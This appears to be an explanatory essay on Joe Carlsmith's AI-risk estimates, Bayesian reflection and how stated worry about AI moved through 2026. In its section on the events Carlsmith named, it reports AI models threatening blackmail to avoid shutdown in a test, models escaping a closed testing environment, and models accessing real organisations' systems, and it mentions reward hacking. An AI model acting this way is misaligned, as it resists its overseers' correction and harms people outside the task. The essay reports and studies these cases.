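| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
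| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Since the first premise has a 65% probability, the risk once such systems exist is 5%/0.65, or about 7.7%. Carlsmith's estimate therefore implied that if he saw machines surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he should be about 92% confident that things would be fine. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%.

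Carlsmith's increase from 5% to above 10% means he had come to think the systems themselves were more dangerous, because certainty that people would build them would have raised his estimate only to 7.7%. If he still put the chance of people building them at 65%, he now put the risk from them above 15%, twice his earlier figure. He made this change before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is an example of someone predicting their own fear and acting on the prediction, rather than becoming afraid after trying a new system, as people do at the start of the essay.

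Carlsmith had warned about this error in the 2021 report, where he wrote that people who assign probabilities to a chain of premises may fail to imagine what they would think if the earlier ones had come true. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement proves little. One reader objected that 95% was a lot of confidence that no such catastrophe would occur. Carlsmith replied that he took the worry seriously, but that it had little force without a look at the detailed evidence.

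Carlsmith also had reasons for a low estimate that didn't come from his gut. He thought that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Pessimistic values for the premises gave about 40% instead of 5%, and his estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% with his mood. A rise to just over 10% is barely outside that range, so it is hard to tell how much of the change corrected a mistake.

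### Which future self to trust

Reflection, the principle of matching one's expected future credence, has well-known exceptions. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sorts them by asking what a person defers to when they trust an adviser. They may trust her information, her judgement, or both. Someone who trusts both completely treats her as an "expert", so that

P(H | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H).

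If the person knows X and she doesn't, they should instead adopt P′(H|X), the credence she would have if she also knew X. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru". His example is a weather forecaster who doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You can make the same adjustment for a future self who will have forgotten things.

Expecting to believe something later is no reason to believe it now if your future self will be reasoning badly. If Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive, that gives him no reason to think so now. Carlsmith's own example is a passenger with a flying phobia, who knows that their estimate of the risk of a crash will shoot up once they are on board but shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith calls the choice between the distant view and the close one a judgement call. On the future of AI, he usually sides with his later self,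 who will have seen much more of it.

Elga thinks people should rarely defer completely, even to good advisers. If a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had gone mad. When people trust an adviser only partly, he advises them to set aside their reasoning about the disputed question and ask who would probably be right in a disagreement of this kind. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 and the other $280. The first can reasonably stick to $28 if they would have expected beforehand that an answer they found absurd would be wrong. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes like this, they should give the two answers equal weight.

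On this approach, a sceptic can't dismiss their future fear of AI just because it looks excessive today. They need to know whether their distant or close-up reactions have been more accurate in the past. Carlsmith's close-up reactions have the better record, but that record consists of surprises about what AI systems can do, and includes no case in which he could check a reaction to how dangerous they are.

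Even partial trust can matter a lot. Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example thinks their future 50% is equally likely to be sound judgement or panic, and that 20% would be right if it is panic. They should then put doom at 35% if the model is scary and at 30% overall, up from the 18% they started with.

Close-up judgement may also get worse. Carlsmith told the Future of Life Institute that AI would bring unprecedented power to manipulate human psychology, and that people would find it harder to trust their guts when every system they met was attractive and sympathetic. If a company has designed a system to charm people, their feelings about it are weak evidence of whether it is safe.

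Gut feelings can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that when a machine does something people once feared, they are still in the same flat with the same back pain, so they can easily conclude that this isn't what they were afraid of. People get used to things fast, but sometimes the earlier fear was too strong and the calm is correct. Carlsmith insists that anyone who would defer to a more frightened future self must also defer to a calmer one, because "yes requires the possibility of no". He offers no test for telling justified calm from calm that comes from getting used to things.

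### Can a gut be wrong about the odds?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the point of contrasting gut and head is that the gut doesn't follow Bayesian rules, so it makes no sense to criticize it for breaking them. That is a fair description of feelings. But a person who is asked for a probability, or has to choose a career, gives one answer, and Bayesian rules apply to that answer wherever it came from.

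Carlsmith's second objection, that his future self can't send him any information, is harder to answer. When he consults his future gut, he is only using his present judgment, so he might as well examine the arguments directly. One can reply that imagining the encounter is a way of examining them. Someone who has never imagined meeting a superintelligent machine may not know how likely they think doom is if someone builds one, and picturing the scene can help them find out. But people can mispredict their reactions, as Carlsmith's remarks about underwhelmed guts imply, and he revised his 5% estimate because of a fear he had only imagined.

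Another reader had always felt that humanity would die out before it spread across the galaxy, since otherwise people alive today would be among a tiny first fraction of all humans. AI risk therefore seemed real to him as soon as he came across it. His gut feeling matched his reasoned view, but the feeling didn't come from any facts about AI, so the match did not confirm the argument.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Carlsmith suggested that people whose gut does lag write out concrete scenarios. Any one scenario is very unlikely to come true, but the scenarios remind people that they will one day make real observations. His example was a GPT-7 that solves Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics. He thinks a sceptic should say now how likely that is and how worried it would make them. A commenter on LessWrong proposed a "premortem", in which people imagine that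 a plan has failed and work out why.

Carlsmith's evidence that vividness matters is informal. He watched two 1980s films about nuclear war, probably *Threads* and *The Day After*, and they shook him although he learned nothing surprising from them. He believes they affected the public in the same way, even though everyone had known about the bomb for decades. But a film can make an unlikely event as frightening as a likely one.

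He now gives the numbers a little more weight than his old rule did, but he accepts that either the numbers or the gut may be wrong. He doesn't want people to suppress their feelings. He said that some effective altruists decide their gut is useless because it can't grasp large numbers, and so lose both information and motivation.

### Saying "oops"

Carlsmith advises against choosing a lower number just to stay consistent with an old estimate. He imagines someone with Thorstad's .00002% who sees alarming demonstrations and feels drawn to 20%. By their earlier standards, the chance of ever reaching 20% was at most one in a million, so they might be tempted to settle on something lower. But the first figure may just have been far too low, and made without a careful forecast of future credences. He treats his own 5% in the same way. By the rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely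 that his estimate would double. He may have received enough worrying evidence in between to explain the change, or he may, he says, have been "just wrong".

The advice also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, because they might otherwise overlook what saves them. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop people from changing their minds more often than respect for their old probabilities does, so he asks others not to mock people who change their minds.

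He also warns that making doom vivid isn't always productive. Staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill, and he told the Future of Life Institute that some people are already too afraid and need to calm their fear.

The essay closes with another foreseeable update. At the end of the film *Schindler's List*, Oskar Schindler has saved more than 1,100 people and breaks down because selling his car could have saved ten more. If the danger from AI proves real, Carlsmith writes, everyone will have feelings about what they did with the time they had, and those feelings are worth anticipating now. A reader on LessWrong replied that Schindler at least knew how to turn money into lives saved, and asked which of the people who had updated about AI had found anything useful to do. Carlsmith also considers the opposite regret. If the concern turns out to be a fantasy, he suspects he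 will have been "actively foolish" rather than innocently mistaken.

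## What happened to the expected updates, mid-2023 to December 2026

In the essay and the podcast interview, Carlsmith mentions both alarming and reassuring things that people in 2023 could expect to see. By December 2026, most of the alarming ones had happened. As in the waterfall example, if someone had given an event a probability of q, seeing it happen could multiply their credence in doom by at most 1/q.

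### The events Carlsmith named

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. Almost everyone expected new versions, so the releases alone justified almost no change in estimates of AI risk. The systems' capabilities were harder to predict. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, though some human contestants scored higher. Someone who had been 80% sure of such a result could raise their credence in doom by at most a quarter, for example from 4% to 5%.

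Carlsmith's podcast example of a GPT-7 that solves Millennium Prize problems came true before there was a GPT-7. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Many people who followed the field closely would have called this unlikely in 2023. The results gave them new evidence about AI's abilities, but little evidence about whether such systems will seek power.

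Some of Carlsmith's sceptics were waiting for experts to worry. Three weeks after the essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sceptics can still decide that the experts are wrong, but they can no longer justify a low estimate of the risk by saying that experts aren't worried.

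Another sceptic wanted a paper in *Nature*. In May 2024 *Science*, a journal of similar standing, published an article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It was a policy article and did not test the argument for doom, so the sceptic may say it doesn't count. If so, they should describe a paper that would count and estimate how likely it is to appear.

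Carlsmith also listed the absence of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) among the things that might comfort a sceptic, but that comfort is no longer available. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic let models read a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the experiment was meant to produce results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

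Researchers who design a scenario to elicit blackmail will probably get some, whether or not the models would be dangerous in real use. Someone who expected such demonstrations should therefore have changed their credence very little on seeing one, however vivid. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because nobody set them up as demonstrations. The July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment. A Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, links to a report that models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during Anthropic's tests.

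The reassuring signs have mostly not appeared. There was no AI winter. Someone who had given one a 30% chance by now could multiply their credence in doom by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, did advance. In May 2024, for example, Anthropic identified millions of concepts inside one of its Claude models. People who had expected no progress there had reason for some relief, but Pachocki's remark about monitoring suggests that it should be modest. Sceptics can also point to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

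These increases can't simply be multiplied together, because better models, striking mathematics and worried experts tend to arrive at the same time. A person who has seen one should be less surprised by the next. Someone who in 2023 gave the whole combination a 25% chance could have raised a 1% estimate to 4% at most.

### How stated worry moved

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, which makes it possible to measure changes in their worry. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions matched those of 2016 and 2022. One asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and to say how likely the long-run result is to be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

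| Year | Researchers surveyed | Median chance of an extremely bad result | Even chance of such machines by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The date by which respondents expected the machines moved 13 years closer, but their median level of worry did not change. The question about risk already assumes that the machines will exist, so expecting them sooner did not require a higher answer. The typical researcher seems to have been surprised by the speed of progress without coming to think AI more dangerous, which is not the pattern Carlsmith describes. The median is a rough measure, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the respondents were not necessarily the same each time.

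The published series also stops in October 2023, five months after the essay. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still lists those results as "coming soon". The series therefore can't show how researchers reacted to GPT-5 or anything later.

The American public's concern about AI rose early. Pew Research Center regularly asks between 5,000 and 11,000 US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Lichtenberg cites three polling series in which opinion on data centres later went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. But people can dislike AI because of jobs or electricity bills, so neither change shows that more of them feared extinction.

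Small differences between surveys can produce large differences in the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* reports that in 2023 the institute asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of one in some number. That gap is far larger than a rise from 5% to 10%. The institute has since started a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, which is the right design. But *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, dates only from 2025, and the organisers have already had to reword one reported result. A critic pointed out that they had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose a given scenario, then reported the answers as the scenario's probability.

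The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from the 2023 survey and put it to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. The two figures can't be read as a threefold rise in worry, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added a phrase to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

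Some people became less worried. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum lowered his estimate of the risk from roughly 5% to 1% over a couple of years, though he admitted he did this by feel. He thought that AGI was further off than it had seemed, that revenue was spreading across many companies so no single one could escape government control, and that the public disliked AI and would support restrictions. He also thought that training on human text might give models more human values than he had expected. A reader asked how these points added up to a fivefold fall. The rule hardly restricts such a fall, however, because it raises credence in survival only from 95% to 99%. To go from 1% to 5%, he would need evidence that he had thought at most 20% likely.

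Another contributor to the forum became more worried, mostly because they decided to trust their own analysis more. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, that analysis gives 42.22%, and the lower figure in the title also takes other people's views into account. New evidence caused only a modest part of the increase, so the change is closer to Carlsmith's "oops" than to an update.

### The alarm of September 2026

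On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan to control superintelligence.

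Little of this was new to people who followed the subject. Hinton had long put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Anthropic said in March 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe. Many readers still found it hard to believe that researchers thought this way, and the blogger Sean Goedecke had to explain that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008.

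Some details were new. Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it is hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising Anthropic's value before its stock-market listing. Outsiders also learned that Hubinger, the head of a safety team, agreed with him. Both facts are good evidence that these people mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger made the most important claim about AI itself. He considered present models low-risk but feared systems that improve themselves, a process he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He noted that the company had said this before.

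Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so view counts don't measure how likely doom is.

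Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, gave a different account in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. He thinks people were finally admitting what they already believed. If so, surveys might record a sudden rise in stated worry even though few people's credences had changed. Each account could be true of different people, and view counts can't be used to tell the two apart.

Axios wrote that the debate had become a "gut-level question", and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the company's next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People inside the labs had used such numbers for years without reacting as passengers would. For them, the alarm resembled Carlsmith's experience with the language models of 2023, when he was shocked by something he had expected. But someone who first learned in September 2026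 that leading researchers give such estimates had new evidence, and could reasonably become much more worried. Carlsmith's essay makes the same exception for people who are surprised to see experts resign.

The estimates may also be gut feelings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton as saying that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Boeing could base its estimate on the records of earlier aircraft, so the comparison makes Hubinger's figure look more precise than it is.

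### Carlsmith's later views

In November 2025, ten months before the alarm over Hubinger's post, Carlsmith published the two claims that made it startling. He gave AI a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Both claims appeared in his announcement that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character.

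"Double-digit" is no more precise than the "above 10%" he had reported in May 2022, so we can't tell from the two statements whether his number rose. He does say that he became more pessimistic, because he had spent much of the past year writing out the most promising plan he could find and concluded that it amounted to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. The change came from thinking, and he doesn't attribute it to a frightening new model. The usual proof of the rule doesn't cover such a change, because it assumes that people have already worked out everything their evidence implies. Still, someone who is sure that more thought will make them more pessimistic has a reason to be more pessimistic already.

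Carlsmith's 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives no new estimate of the risk. Its extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10% belong to a hypothetical race between two countries, which he uses to show that each may prefer to go slowly if the other does. His argument for delay depends less on the size of the risk than on how fast safety research reduces it. He assumes that other existential dangers add about 0.1% a year, and that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying in any year. Under ideal conditions, a year's delay is then worthwhile if safety research cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least a few years. He also asks people who dismiss the danger what would change their minds, and what they would then think of slowing down.

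### Telling error from learning

None of this shows that any particular person updated badly. Someone who went from 5% to 10% may have made a mistake, but the rule allows up to half of people who start at 5% to double their estimate. Counting more people helps less than it seems to, because they were all watching the same events, so a thousand people who become more worried after the same release are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

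A long run of changes in one direction doesn't prove irrationality either. Economists have known for years that professional forecasters' errors in one year help predict their errors in the next. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) show in *Learning about the Long Run* that rational forecasters would make such errors too if they didn't know the process behind the data and had to learn its slow-moving features as they went. The paper reproduces the pattern in forecasts of interest rates and US economic growth. Farmer and colleagues argue that inattention is an unlikely explanation because these forecasters follow the figures constantly.

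For example, suppose that AI progress is either fast, with a breakthrough in 80% of years, or slow, with one in 20% of years, and that an observer thinks both equally likely. Three breakthroughs in a row raise their credence in fast progress from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. At the start, the observer gave this run only a 26% chance, and the other histories they thought possible contained enough falls to balance the rise. The rise looks easy to foresee afterwards because critics see only the history that happened, whereas the rule averages over all of them.

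People who were unsure how fast AI would improve can use this defence. It does not help the people Carlsmith has in mind, who expected the improvement and were frightened by it anyway. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing what they predicted in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares such predictions with the results. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, and the median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. A forecaster who predicted those results correctly has no reason to become much more worried because of them.

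With many forecasts, researchers can test for bias directly. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this for language models. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, disputed opinions and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and used another model to rate the confidence expressed at each step. They then fitted a line to the results:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

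The score, β₁, should average zero for a Bayesian, because the starting belief should not help predict the change. A score of 0.1 means that a claim the model initially believes at 80% gains, on average, five percentage points more than one it believes at 30%. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so they tended to strengthen their existing beliefs. Higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions on the forecasting questions. When two copies of a model debated those questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative, and none differed clearly from zero.

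He and colleagues twice repeat the common misreading of the rule, once writing that "the direction of belief updates should not be predictable in advance". Their calculation avoids the mistake because it uses the size of each change. They considered a version that used only direction, but rejected it because it ignored size and gave random-looking results. A better reason to reject it is that it would count Carlsmith's newspaper reader as biased for rightly expecting a small rise.

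The score would also miss the error that worries Carlsmith. If everyone on a panel became ten points more worried regardless of where they started, β₁ would be zero and the whole increase would appear in β₀. A Bayesian's β₀ should be zero as well, so anyone studying worry about AI would have to check both.

Even then, nobody can check people's estimates of the probability of doom against the outcome in time to be useful. But researchers could ask people now how worried they would be if a specific event happened, then ask how worried they are once it has happened. A single mismatch could be due to other news in between. If people were repeatedly more worried than they had predicted, including after events they had correctly called likely, that would be good evidence of the lagging gut feeling that Carlsmith describes.
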